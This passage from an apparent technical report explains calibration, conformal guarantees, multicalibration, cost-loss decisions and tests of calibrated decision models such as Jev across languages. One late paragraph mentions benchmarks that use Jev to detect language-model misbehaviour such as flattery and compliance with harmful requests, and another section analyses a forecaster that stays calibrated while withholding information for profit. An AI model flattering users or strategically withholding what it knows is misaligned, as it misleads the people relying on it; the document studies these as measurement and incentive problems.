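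A 95% guarantee for every individual patient would rule this out. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can provide one without assumptions about the distribution. If the patients' measurements vary continuously, no past patient matches the new one exactly, and the new patient's outcome might be nothing like those of patients with similar measurements. A method that must allow for every possibility has to give intervals of infinite expected length. Perez-Lebel and colleagues note that true probabilities are no easier to guarantee for individuals. Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes helps, but the guarantee then depends on how well that assumption holds.

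Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to cover 99.5% of all patients. Misses then affect 0.5% of patients, so even if they all fell in the same tenth of the population, that group's miss rate would be 5%. In general, an average miss rate of αδ ensures a miss rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. Their main theorem is that any method that meets this guarantee for all such groups and all distributions must produce intervals about as long, on average, as those from the crude method or a randomised variation of it.

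The size of this tradeoff depends on how the errors are distributed. The table is based on the assumption that they follow a bell curve with the same spread for everyone. It also lists the smallest number of held-out patients for which split conformal prediction gives a finite interval.

| Groups promised 95% coverage | Average coverage needed | Margin on each side, in standard deviations | Minimum held-out patients |
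|---|---|---|---|
| The whole population only | 95% | 1.96 | 19 |
| Every group of at least 10% | 99.5% | 2.81 | 199 |
| Every group of at least 1% | 99.95% | 3.48 | 1,999 |

Intervals that are 43% wider, as in the second row, might be tolerable, but more extreme errors would require much wider ones. The wider margin is also the same for everyone, so a planner can't tell from it that the patients under 25 were the ones who needed it.

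Demanding a guarantee for every group is also strange, because some groups are collections of patients who have nothing in common except that the model is wrong about them. Barber and colleagues show that useful guarantees become possible for a limited family of groups. Their method uses each group's held-out errors to calculate a margin for that group, then gives each patient the widest margin among the groups that the patient belongs to. How limited the family must be depends on its VC dimension, which is roughly the largest number of points that the family can divide up in every possible way. When the VC dimension is small compared with the number of patients in the smallest group, the intervals are close to the best of their kind. When it exceeds about twice the total number of patients, the intervals must be as wide as they would be for a guarantee covering every group.

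A more recent approach limits how unevenly the misses can be spread. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) treats the miss rate as a function that varies across neighbourhoods of similar cases, and controls its size, mainly through its root mean square. Suppose the limit on the root mean square is 5%. A method that never misses in half the neighbourhoods and misses 10% of the time in the rest has an average miss rate of 5%, but it fails because its root mean square is 7.1%.

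The stricter limit makes large failures rarer. An average of 5% allows a miss rate of 25% in as many as a fifth of neighbourhoods, whereas a root mean square of 5% allows it in at most 4% of them. Lee and Ren prove that their procedure achieves its target exactly with a finite sample and no assumptions about the distribution, but it does not identify the neighbourhoods with high miss rates. In easy cases, its prediction sets were about as narrow as those of ordinary conformal prediction.

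### Calibrating many groups at once

Multicalibration is the strongest reply to the objection that calibration hides failures in subgroups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it as a measure of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They worried that a lender's algorithm might learn little about a poor community and give all its members the same low chance of repaying a loan. The predictions could be calibrated for the community as a whole but quite wrong about its creditworthy members.

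Their remedy starts with a collection of groups, which may overlap and need have nothing to do with legally protected categories. The collection could include every group that a combination of four recorded attributes can describe. A predictor is multicalibrated if it is calibrated, up to a tolerance α, inside every group in the collection at once. The algorithm that achieves this is a loop:

1. Start by predicting 1/2 for everyone.
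2. Pick a group and a narrow band of scores, and find the members of the group whose current predictions lie in that band.
3. Compare their average prediction with the share of positive outcomes among them in a labelled sample.
4. If the difference is too large, shift all their predictions by that amount, without going below 0 or above 1.
5. Continue until no sufficiently large combination of group and band needs a correction.

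The loop can also start from an existing model. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, analyse a general version that finds and corrects the worst violation in each round. Applied to the constant pedestrian detector with "rain" and "dry" as groups, it would lower the score from 0.946 to 0.55 in rain and raise it to 0.99 in dry weather. These two corrections would remove all the grouping loss found by splitting the data by weather.

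The loop always stops, even though correcting the predictions for one group can make them worse for another group that overlaps with it. Each correction reduces the total squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least a fixed amount. Nobody can observe that distance, but it is finite at the start, so the number of corrections is limited. This limit does not depend on how many groups there are.

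The loop also reuses its data. Each correction changes which people fall into which band, so later queries depend on earlier results, and the algorithm could fit chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this with techniques from data privacy. The algorithm submits its current guess for a group and receives a noisy corrected value only if the guess is clearly wrong.

They show that the following number of labelled cases is enough, up to a constant factor and with |C| for the number of groups and γ for the smallest group's share of the population:

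log |C| / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this figure. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. This is an upper bound, so real problems may need far fewer cases. Still, adding groups clearly requires many fewer extra cases than demanding more precision. Computing time, however, grows in proportion to the number of groups unless they have structure that makes the search easier.

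Multicalibration doesn't have to make predictions less accurate. According to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, correcting any given predictor raises its expected squared error by less than 6α, and large changes to the predictions improve them. Ye and Li find that, in practice, running the correction loop for too long can fit noise and increase the overall error, so it matters when to stop. The two results are compatible because the theorem assumes enough data to estimate every correction well. In a simulation, Ye and Li also found that a random forest was often more accurate overall than a simple linear model but more biased within groups, so a more accurate model still needs to be checked on groups.

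### When the population changes

Multicalibration also helps when the test set is nine-tenths dry and the night is entirely wet. Statisticians usually handle such a change by reweighting the old data, which here means counting rainy scenes ten times as much and dry scenes not at all. But finding the weights requires data from the new population, which a planner may not have.

Kim and colleagues, whose work *HappyMap* (2023) extends, showed that multicalibration can correct average predictions for new populations in advance. If a predictor is multicalibrated over a class of possible weightings, its average prediction for a new population is about as accurate as the best reweighting in that class would make it, a property they call universal adaptability. For the detector, any mixture of rainy and dry scenes is a weighting of two groups, so the corrected scores average 0.55 on a wet night and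 0.77 on a half-wet night, and both averages are correct.

The guarantee has two conditions. First, the chosen class must be able to represent the change, at least approximately. It could not represent a shift to snowy scenes if the test set had none. Second, only the mix of inputs may change, not the relation between inputs and outcomes. If a new camera blurred wet images, the detector could be wrong in 60% of rainy scenes, and the score of 0.55 would then be too high.

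Verma and colleagues study a single predictor used for several populations, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes may differ. Even the predictor that minimises the worst-case loss can be better calibrated for some populations than for others, and they conclude that this disparity is fundamental. For example, the same input might correspond to a 90% risk in one hospital and a 50% risk in another. Unless the input also identifies the hospital, the model must give the same score in both, and that score will be wrong in at least one.

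### How close this comes to a competence statement

Multicalibration lets a planner use average scores to estimate accuracy under a specific condition. If the groups include rainy nights, the planner could run the detector on a large, representative set of scenes from last month's rainy nights and use the average score, say 55%, as an estimate of accuracy, without labelling any of the scenes. The planner would then have a performance figure for a competence statement and the condition it applies to.

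But the algorithm checks only the groups in its collection, so someone has to think of including rain. A long list of attribute combinations helps only if the relevant attribute is in the data or the software can work it out from the input. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be too sparse, or the attributes too limited, for the guarantee to mean much. The smallest groups are the hardest to check, and the condition that worries an operator may be a rare one. A new variant of the task is harder still, because a different standard of success requires new labels for every case.

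A detector can also be calibrated within a group without being competent there. The corrected score of 0.55 in rain matches how often the detector is right, but a detector with that accuracy is not fit for use in driving in the rain. A group average also doesn't show whether the errors occur one at a time or all together.

Finally, the loop outputs a corrected predictor but no statement about rain. To correct the scores, the software must compare predictions with outcomes for each group, so it has already computed much of what a competence statement needs. The developers could publish those figures, along with the number of cases each is based on.

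## When a calibrated probability is enough for a decision

A calibrated probability is enough for some decisions. The clearest case is using a weather forecast to decide whether to protect something against bad weather. The argument for relying on the forecast rests on five assumptions: each forecast serves one decision, the population of cases is stable, the user knows the costs, the user has no information beyond the forecast, and the forecaster has no stake in what the user does.

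### The cost-loss model

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, sets out the standard model, which dates back to the early twentieth century. Protection costs C, whether or not the bad weather comes. A user without protection loses L if it comes and nothing if it doesn't. When the probability of bad weather is p, going without protection costs pL on average, so protection is cheaper whenever

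p > C / L

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) gives an example in which a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents, so the user should act whenever the forecast probability of bad weather is above 10%. The same rule sets the threshold for accepting a machine's outputs. A person should review an output if the probability that it is wrong is greater than the cost of the review divided by the loss the review would prevent.

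Cost-loss ratios vary widely among users. Richardson lists estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A forecaster who issues only yes-or-no warnings can't suit them all. In one winter's five-day rain forecasts, such warnings were worthless to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold.

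Suppose a council pays $1,000 a night to grit its roads and loses $8,000 on any icy night without grit, so its cost-loss ratio is 0.125. Over 100 nights, the forecast chance of ice is 60% on 20 nights and 5% on the other 80. The forecasts are calibrated, so ice forms on 12 of the 20 nights and 4 of the 80.

| Policy | Cost over 100 nights |
|---|---|
| Never grit | $128,000 |
| Grit every night | $100,000 |
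| Grit when the forecast exceeds 12.5% | $52,000 |
| Grit only on the nights when ice forms | $16,000 |

The forecasts save the council $48,000 of the $84,000 that perfect foresight would save. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.03 and the same forecasts for frost would protect the trees every night with or without the forecasts, so they neither help nor harm this owner.

Every user of this kind who acts on calibrated forecasts pays, on average, the mean of the smaller of C and pL. This is never more than the smaller of C and the average loss without protection, which is the best a user can do with the base rate alone. Acting on calibrated forecasts is therefore safe on average, but calibration doesn't guarantee that they are useful, because a forecaster who always gives the base rate is calibrated and saves users nothing.

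Slight miscalibration does limited damage to decisions. *Persuasive Calibration* (Feng and Tang, 2025) cites a result by Hu and Wu that, when payoffs are between 0 and 1, recalibrating the forecasts can raise the average payoff by at most twice the expected calibration error (ECE).

Developers of AI weather models still use the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023) and *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, both report the most a user could have saved at each ratio of protection cost to preventable loss (C/L), using whichever probability threshold for acting turned out best. A user who sets the threshold at C/L is sure of saving that much only if the probabilities are calibrated.

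Coding injury reports nearly meets all five assumptions. The program assigns each code separately, the agency can keep testing it on new reports, and the agency has little reason to deceive itself about its own program. A calibrated score and a sensible threshold therefore provide most of what the agency needs.

### Uncertain costs and a changing population

A user who doesn't know C/L can't choose a threshold, and Richardson warns that an arbitrary threshold may waste much of the forecast's benefit. The model also assumes that users can put numbers on the consequences and care only about their long-run average expense. If one bad frost would bankrupt a small farm, the farmer might sensibly protect the crop at a probability below C/L.

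In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2025) looked for real weather decisions with explicit cost functions and found none, perhaps because such figures are commercially or politically sensitive. They instead wrote plausible cost functions for frost protection, heat protection and wind power, and used them to compare a machine-learning model with a conventional one. The model that scored better on the usual forecast measures did not reliably lead to better decisions, and the ranking could change even between similar tasks.

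In the wind-power task, a provider has to promise one of ten amounts of power or switch the turbines off, and pays a penalty for any shortfall. The provider needs the probability of every possible amount, so a calibrated probability of "strong wind" is not enough. Raeth and Ludwig note that a fully calibrated distribution would, in theory, lead to optimal decisions whatever the costs. But full calibration is hard to achieve and verify, and weaker forms typically guarantee nothing about decisions.

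Costs can also depend on what happened before. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* allows for losses that compound and for users who lose trust after repeated false alarms, and finds that the value of forecasts is highly sensitive to the assumptions about compounding. Users with low cost-loss ratios face many false alarms. An orchard owner with a ratio of 0.03 is right to act on calibrated forecasts of 4%, but the protection will be unnecessary 96 times in 100, which must make the policy hard to stick to.

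To see why a stable population matters, suppose that the climate changes and ice now forms on 15% of the nights with a 5% forecast. The council should grit on those nights, but it won't if it relies on the forecast. Richardson points out that forecasters can correct such a bias by relabelling the probabilities, here by replacing 5% with 15%. But they first need a record of outcomes under the new conditions, and the council bears the losses from ice while they collect it.

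### Ten detections on one mission

A score describes one output, but many tasks need several outputs to be right. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, illustrate this with a coin. One forecaster believes the coin lands heads two-thirds of the time, independently on each toss. Another believes it always lands the same way, with a two-thirds chance that it is always heads and a one-third chance that it is always tails. Both put the probability of tails on the next toss at 1/3, so no test of single predictions can distinguish them. But the first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second still gives it 1/3.

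The difference affects decisions even when no sequence of events is involved. In another example from the same paper, a service recommends two films and succeeds if the customer enjoys at least one. There are two equally common types of customer: one is almost certain to enjoy film A and dislike film B, and the other is the reverse. Films C and D each have a 62% chance of pleasing a random customer, compared with 50% each for A and B. Choosing the films with the highest individual probabilities leads to C and D, but either type of customer has a more than 10% chance of disliking both. If the service recommends A and B instead, almost every customer will enjoy one of them.

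Suppose a drone makes ten detections on each mission, each with a score of 0.99. If 99% of the detections are correct, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but the number of missions that go wrong still depends on how the errors are distributed across missions.

| Share of missions with | Independent errors | All errors on the same missions |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 90.4% | 99% |
| One error | 9.1% | 0% |
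| Two or more errors | 0.4% | 1% |

The first figure is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times. If a single error ruins a mission, clustered errors are much better because they spoil one mission in 100 instead of almost ten. If the crew can cope with one error but not several, independent errors are better. An operator who has only the scores can't tell which column applies.

Clustered errors have another advantage if someone can identify their cause. Suppose the drone makes all its errors in fog, and fog affects 10 missions in 1,000. An operator who checks the weather and cancels those ten will fly the other 990 without an error. When errors are independent, cancelling ten missions doesn't help, because 90.4% of the remaining 990 will be free of errors whichever ten the operator picks.

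Real causes rarely ruin every mission they affect. If fog affects 20 missions and ruins half of them, cancelling all 20 prevents ten failures and gives up ten successes. That is worthwhile if cancelling a mission costs less than half as much as a failure. This is the cost-loss rule applied to whole missions, and its probability is the failure rate in fog, which belongs in a competence statement. The operator also has to be able to recognise the condition before take-off. A loose cable could cluster the errors just as strongly, but the operator can't cancel a mission because of a fault that nobody has noticed.

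*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods of training neural networks on randomly generated classification problems. The methods performed almost equally on single predictions, with accuracy between 79.0% and 79.6% and an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.078 and 0.085. When the researchers scored joint predictions of ten labels at a time, the error ranged from 0.95 to 1.38. The method with the highest ECE ranked second on joint predictions, and the one with the lowest ECE ranked second to last.

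The methods were also tested on a task in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Performance on this task correlated highly with the quality of joint predictions, but not significantly with the quality of single predictions. The problems were artificial and had only two input variables, so they show that the gap can be large but not how large it is for a drone in fog.

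### A random outcome or missing knowledge

A calibrated 50% can have two different explanations. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts heads with a probability of 50%. The coin may be fair, in which case no forecaster could do better, or there may be two kinds of coin with opposite biases that the model cannot tell apart. In the second case, which is an example of grouping loss, more information would improve the prediction.

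The distinction matters to anyone who can gather information before committing. Osband and colleagues compare a fair coin with one that always lands on the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. The chance of heads on the first flip is 50% for both. But suppose somebody has ten flips, can choose the coin each time and wants as many heads as possible. Flipping only the fair coin gives five heads on average. Starting with the other coin, then keeping it if it lands heads and switching to the fair coin if it lands tails, gives an average of 7.25.

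Johnson and colleagues found a way to measure the missing knowledge. They train a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question, such as labels that two people gave to the same ambiguous picture. The model predicts the first answer and then predicts the second with the first in view, which they call cheating. If the coin is known to be fair, seeing one flip doesn't change the prediction for the next. If its bias is unknown, a first head makes a second more likely. The quantity they calculate for an answer y is

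V = P(y) × [P(y again, after seeing y) − P(y)]

Suppose half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The probability of a first head is 0.5. The probability of a second head after a first is 0.82, because a coin that has landed heads is probably a 90% coin. So V is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5), or 0.16. Its square root, 0.4, is the difference between the reported 50% and each coin's true probability. For a fair coin, V is zero.

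They prove that this works whenever the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated. Such a model also gives the correct variance of the true probabilities around its single prediction, which they call second-order calibration. On ambiguous images, their method estimated this variance better than several existing methods. Some of those, including the common one of training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, can give low uncertainty estimates when all the networks make the same mistake.

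The method needs two independent outcomes for the same input, and many problems have only one. Two doctors can label the same scan, but whether a patient's cancer returns can be observed only once. A large V shows that knowledge is missing, but an operator would still have to find out whether the cause is a missing patient history, a lack of examples of a rare disease, or a dirty lens.

### A user who knows something more

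Operators often have information that the system may lack. A doctor has met the patient, and a driver can see that it is raining. They need to know whether the score already reflects that information. If a detector gives a score of 0.7 on a rainy night, a driver who doesn't know this may count the rain twice by lowering the score, or fail to count it at all by leaving the score alone.

*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that calibrated scores are not always enough for good decisions. In the paper's model, a doctor forms an initial confidence that a treatment will help, sees a system's score for the same thing, and then decides whether to treat. The paper assumes that a rational doctor never becomes less inclined to treat when either the confidence or the score rises and everything else stays the same. It then constructs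 infinitely many cases in which every such doctor makes worse decisions than the two pieces of information allow, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated and the doctor's own confidence is a sound guide.

Their smallest example has six equally common combinations of confidence and score. With numbers filled in, the share of patients whom treatment would help looks like this:

| Doctor's own confidence | Score 0.4 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.8 |
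|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | – | – |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | – |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The scores are calibrated, because each column averages to the score at its head. The doctor's confidence is also informative, since treatment helps 20% of patients in the low row, 50% in the medium row and 60% in the high row. If the doctor should treat whenever the chance of benefit is above 50%, a highly confident doctor should treat patients with a score of 0.4 but not those with a score of 0.5.

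The best policy makes the right choice for 80% of patients. A doctor who follows the natural order can reach at most 70%, by treating everyone in the three cells where treatment usually helps and also the highly confident cases at 0.5. That is still better than the 60% that either the score or the doctor's confidence achieves alone, so the calibrated score helps, but not as much as it could. To follow the best policy, a doctor would have to trust the records enough to treat at 0.4 and refuse at 0.5, which would take an unusual degree of trust.

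The table is contrived, but one pair of cells in the wrong order is enough for the theorem. The problem can arise even when the score is the exact probability of benefit given everything in the system's data, which is usually the most developers hope for. The doctor's confidence also depends on things outside those data, and the score averages over them.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further condition called human alignment. It holds perfectly if the chance of benefit never falls when the score and the user's own confidence both rise or stay the same. In that case, at least one best policy is never less likely to act when both are higher. If the condition is violated by no more than a small amount α, and a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the best policy of this kind scores on average at most 2.5α below the best policy overall.

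Multicalibration is one way to achieve this, with the user's levels of confidence as the groups. In the table, it would change the highly confident doctor's scores from 0.4 to 0.8 and from 0.5 to 0.2. Only treating patients with scores above 0.5 would then be the right decision for 80% of patients. However, the system would need to ask for the doctor's confidence before showing a score, and the same patient could receive different scores with different doctors. In existing data on people's decisions in four tasks, alignment was closest in the only task where people advised by the system outperformed the system alone.

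Alignment also makes good decisions easier to learn. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, consider a user who makes T decisions and sees the outcome after each one. They measure regret, which is the total benefit lost in comparison with somebody who knew the best policy from the start. If the user has H levels of confidence and the system has B possible scores, then in the worst case regret grows at least in proportion to

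√(H × B × T)

because the user has to learn separately what to do for each combination. Under perfect alignment, the user needs only one threshold on the score for each level of confidence, and regret can be kept in proportion to

√(H × T × log T)

which no longer depends on the number of scores. With four levels of confidence and 13 scores, as in one of their data sets, the user has four thresholds to learn and not 52 separate rules. These results describe what an algorithm could learn from the record, and people may well learn more slowly. They also require the user to see the outcome after either choice, but a bank that turns down a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

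### A forecaster with something to sell

The last assumption is that the forecaster doesn't care what the user does. Suppose a company sells frost protection by the night and also issues the frost forecasts. The chance of frost is 30% on half the nights and 90% on the rest (Feng and Tang use these probabilities to illustrate calibration). Protection costs a fruit grower $50 a night, and an unprotected frost costs $100, so the grower buys protection whenever the forecast is above 50%.

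If the company forecasts honestly, the grower protects the fruit on half the nights, at an average expense of $40 a night. But the company could instead forecast 60% every night, which would be perfectly calibrated because frost occurs on 60% of nights. The grower would then buy protection every night for $50, and the company would sell twice as much. The grower would be no worse off than with the base rate alone, as the cost-loss model guarantees, but the company would have withheld everything else it knew.

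*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) studies how a forecaster can influence a user who trusts anyone with a calibrated record. In the long run, the forecaster can pool cases with different probabilities in any mixture it likes, announce their average, and still pass the calibration test. Forecasts more extreme than the true probabilities fail the test, because the events don't happen at the announced rates. So a calibrated record rules out exaggeration, but it allows the forecaster to be as vague as is profitable. In one example, a financial platform earns more when users stay longer to look for information, and its best strategy can be to issue less precise forecasts than it could.

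Feng and Tang study what happens if the user tolerates some calibration error, as users must in practice. Suppose that protection costs the grower $64, which puts the threshold at 64%. The grower would no longer buy it if the company honestly announced the average of 60%, but the company can announce 65% every night with an ECE of only 0.05. The grower then spends $64 a night on protection, when going without would cost $60 on average. This small error leaves the grower worse off than having no forecast, which cannot happen under perfect calibration. But more tolerance can also help the user, and Feng and Tang give an example in which it does so by making it profitable for the forecaster to reveal more.

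A vendor of machine-learning software could have the same incentive if it charges for each accepted output. With an acceptance threshold of 0.9, the calibrated pedestrian detector with a constant score would have all its outputs accepted, while the other calibrated version would have only its dry-weather outputs accepted. The vendor would earn more from the less informative scores.

Users can protect themselves by checking calibration separately under conditions they can observe. If frost is more likely on clear nights, a grower who keeps separate records for clear and cloudy nights will soon notice that frost follows the 60% forecast on 90% of clear nights and 30% of cloudy ones. But the company can still give the same forecast for nights with different risks if the grower can't tell them apart.

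## Tests of calibrated models under changed conditions

A model that is calibrated on one set of cases can fail on another in two ways. It may lose its calibration, so that, for example, outputs with a score of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time. Or it may stay calibrated but make more mistakes, or become worse at separating right outputs from wrong ones by score. The first kind of failure shows that calibration on one set of cases does not guarantee calibration on others, but only the second shows directly that a calibrated score can mislead an operator.

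*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig et al., 2019) compared several ways of computing confidence on test data that differed more and more from the training data. Calibration generally got worse as the difference grew, and recalibrating on the original data beforehand did not prevent this. Models released in 2026 are a fairer test because their developers train them specifically to be calibrated.

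### Models trained for calibration

A typed decision model receives some text, a question and a list of possible answers from a program, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The company TypeSafe released the first one, Jev, in September 2026. Jev is available only as a paid online service, and TypeSafe trains it by reinforcement learning to give calibrated probabilities. Laya, a rival model with public weights, learns from a reward that is highest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Software can act on these probabilities directly, for instance by sending a customer's message to the billing department whenever the score for "billing" is above an acceptance threshold.

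Jev's scores can be very good. Brom tested it on 1,000 Portuguese requests to a voice assistant, with five possible meanings for each, and measured an ECE of 0.020. The scores also separated correct answers from wrong ones well (AUROC 0.905). Jev gave 728 answers a probability of 1.00, and 724 of them (99.45%) were correct. This fits the score because Jev rounds to two decimals, so 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 upwards.

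### A promise made in English

Brom then tested whether a threshold chosen in one language would work in others. Brom used requests from MASSIVE, a data set that has each request in 52 locales (languages as used in particular countries). The answer options stayed the same and only the language of the request changed, so that differences in results could not come from easier or harder questions.

Brom tested a guarantee that at least 95% of the answers the software accepts without review will be correct. The test repeatedly drew samples from 1,000 American English requests and used each sample to choose a threshold that appeared to meet the guarantee. Brom then applied each threshold unchanged to 1,000 other requests in each of the remaining 51 locales. The guarantee counted as holding in a locale if no more than about 5% of the thresholds let accuracy among accepted answers fall below 95%.

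Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) stayed between 0.009 and 0.030 in all 51 locales, but the promise held in only 8 of them. In each of the other 43, it failed at between 31% and 100% of the thresholds. Monitoring calibration error alone would not have revealed these failures.

In English, Jev was right so often that the software could accept more than 99% of its answers and still achieve 96.2% accuracy, 1.2 percentage points more than promised. Jev's accuracy in the other locales was between 0.3 and 9.4 points lower than in English, with the largest losses in Javanese, Swahili, Khmer and Welsh. The software achieved the promised accuracy in every locale where the loss was at most 1.1 points, and in none where it was larger. Jev's scores fell along with its accuracy, which kept the ECE low, but the threshold was so lenient that the lower scores made little difference.

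This can happen even with perfect calibration. Suppose a model gives only two scores, 0.99 and 0.72, and both exactly match its accuracy in each of two languages, but the second language has more cases scored 0.72.

| | English | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with a score of 0.99 | 90% | 70% |
| Outputs with a score of 0.72 | 10% | 30% |
| Accuracy if software accepts everything | 96.3% | 90.9% |
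| Accuracy if software accepts only scores above 0.95 | 99% | 99% |
| Outputs sent to a person under the stricter rule | 10% | 30% |

A developer who tests the model in English finds that accepting every answer meets the promised accuracy of 95%. The same rule fails in the second language, although the scores are still calibrated there. The stricter rule works in both languages because it depends on how often answers with a given score are correct, not on how common each score is in English.

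Brom's result therefore shows only that a threshold chosen to achieve a certain average can fail elsewhere. An operator who accepted only scores above 0.95 might have kept the promise in many more locales, but would still have to check, since an ECE of 0.03 averaged over all outputs allows a larger error among the high scores. The count of 43 failures also treats near misses and serious failures alike, so a locale with 94.9% accuracy counts the same as one with 87%.

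But the stricter rule would not help much with planning. In the example, it triples the number of outputs that people have to review, and no one could predict this from the English results. A manager deciding how many Welsh-speaking reviewers to hire needs a figure for Welsh. Anyone can also check the language of a request in advance, so a competence statement could list the accuracy for each language.

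### Fewer errors caught

Jev's scores also stayed close to its accuracy in the regional languages of Indonesia. Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026), in *Does System One Transfer?*, tested it on three sets of sentences that native speakers had translated from Indonesian. Jev classified the sentiment of each sentence in two sets and chose among five emotions in the third. Before opening the test data, the researchers registered their predictions, including that the ECE would be higher in regional languages than in Indonesian.

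The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.036 lower in one set and 0.020 lower in another, and did not differ significantly in the third. Jev's accuracy, however, depended heavily on the language. It was 37 percentage points higher when Jev was given the Indonesian original instead of the Buginese text.

Fadli and colleagues found that scores in regional languages were less useful for deciding which answers to withhold. They ranked the answers from the highest score to the lowest, calculated the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and averaged these rates. This average was higher, and therefore worse, for regional languages in all three sets. They conclude that withholding answers below a threshold score removes fewer errors per answer withheld in regional languages than in Indonesian.

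A model's scores can be calibrated in two languages but help find errors in only one. Suppose a model gives 80 Indonesian sentences a score of 0.95 and 20 others a score of 0.4. If the scores are calibrated, 4 of the first group and 12 of the second are wrong, so sending the 20 low-scoring sentences to a person catches 12 of the 16 errors. Suppose the model also gives 100 Buginese sentences a score of 0.6, and 60 are right. These scores are perfectly calibrated too, but they are all the same, so sending any 20 sentences to a person catches about 8 of the 40 errors.

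The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks, because the measure also gets worse when a model makes more errors but ranks them just as well as before. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, testing 25 open-weight decision models on the same items in 14 languages. The AUROC, which does not automatically fall when errors become more common, averaged 0.889 in English and 0.867 in the other languages. On the items available in Tamil, it was 0.895 in English and 0.853 in Tamil. Discrimination was therefore modestly worse outside English, at least in these models.

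The Indonesian scores were still useful. When Fadli and colleagues sent the 30% of Jev's emotion decisions with the lowest scores to IndoBERT, a small model trained on the task, the combination had a macro-F1 of 0.676, compared with 0.629 for Jev alone and 0.647 for IndoBERT alone. Macro-F1 is a measure of accuracy that gives every emotion equal weight.

### The same model, poorly calibrated

In other tests, Jev was not calibrated to begin with, so the results cannot show that calibrated scores mislead people. They do show that good calibration on one task is weak evidence of good calibration on another. When Brom gave Jev new kinds of text, Jev's ECE was 0.076 on news headlines, 0.087 on Portuguese news that might be fake, 0.162 on the truth of political claims and 0.171 on financial tweets. Its most confident answers about political claims had an average score of 0.82, but 60% of them were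 correct.

Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with search results. In *Beyond Ranking*, they asked Jev whether passages were relevant to a query and compared its probabilities with the judgements of human assessors. Only 66% of the passages to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9 were relevant. Jev gave 1,006 of the 2,786 passages a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the assessors disagreed with it on 158 of these.

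In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on generated support tickets, phishing emails and other texts whose correct labels follow from written rules. Jev's confidence scores on the main questions were consistently too low. In one test, however, they removed a piece of information from the tickets so that two priority levels fitted equally well. No answer deserved a probability above 50%, but Jev gave its preferred answer 89% on average.

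The wording of the question also mattered. When Sharma and colleagues restated the same priority rule in different ways, without trying to mislead the model, Jev's accuracy varied by 24 percentage points. A competence statement that covers "assigning priorities to support tickets" would be incomplete unless it included the question the developers used.

These findings are consistent with Brom's good results on voice requests, because a model is calibrated for a particular population of cases. Jev can give accurate scores for voice requests but scores that are too high for search results and too low for support tickets. TypeSafe's training may have made good calibration more likely, but it cannot guarantee that the scores will be accurate on a customer's own task.

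Combining tasks can obscure miscalibration. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, used Jev to detect misbehaviour by language models, such as flattery or compliance with harmful requests. Its ECE was 0.047 over all the benchmarks together, but the median across individual benchmarks was 0.168. Small samples raise the ECE even for a perfectly calibrated model, and Guo and colleagues calculated that chance alone would produce a median of 0.074. The rest came mainly from the gap between Jev's average probability and the actual rate of misbehaviour, which was 12.5 percentage points in a typical benchmark. Overestimates on some benchmarks partly cancelled out underestimates on others in the combined figure.

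The same can happen within one task. Brom recalibrated Laya's multilingual version on Portuguese voice requests and brought its overall ECE down to 0.045, but the ECE for requests about dates and times was 0.312. Part of that gap comes from the small size of the group, but an error this large would matter to someone building a calendar assistant. Jev's worst group had an ECE of 0.077, so in this case the overall ECE hid a large error only for the weaker model.

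### When accuracy and calibration fail together

Du and colleagues found a mixture of both kinds of failure in 25 models, which were less accurate and somewhat overconfident in languages other than English. In English, the models' average confidence score exceeded their accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. In the other 13 languages, their accuracy was on average 3.5 points lower, but their confidence was only 1.8 points lower.

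Du and colleagues chose a confidence threshold for each model that gave 95% accuracy on accepted English answers. The same thresholds gave 90% accuracy in Tamil, doubling the error rate among accepted answers, even though they accepted a smaller share of answers (80%, compared with 85% in English).

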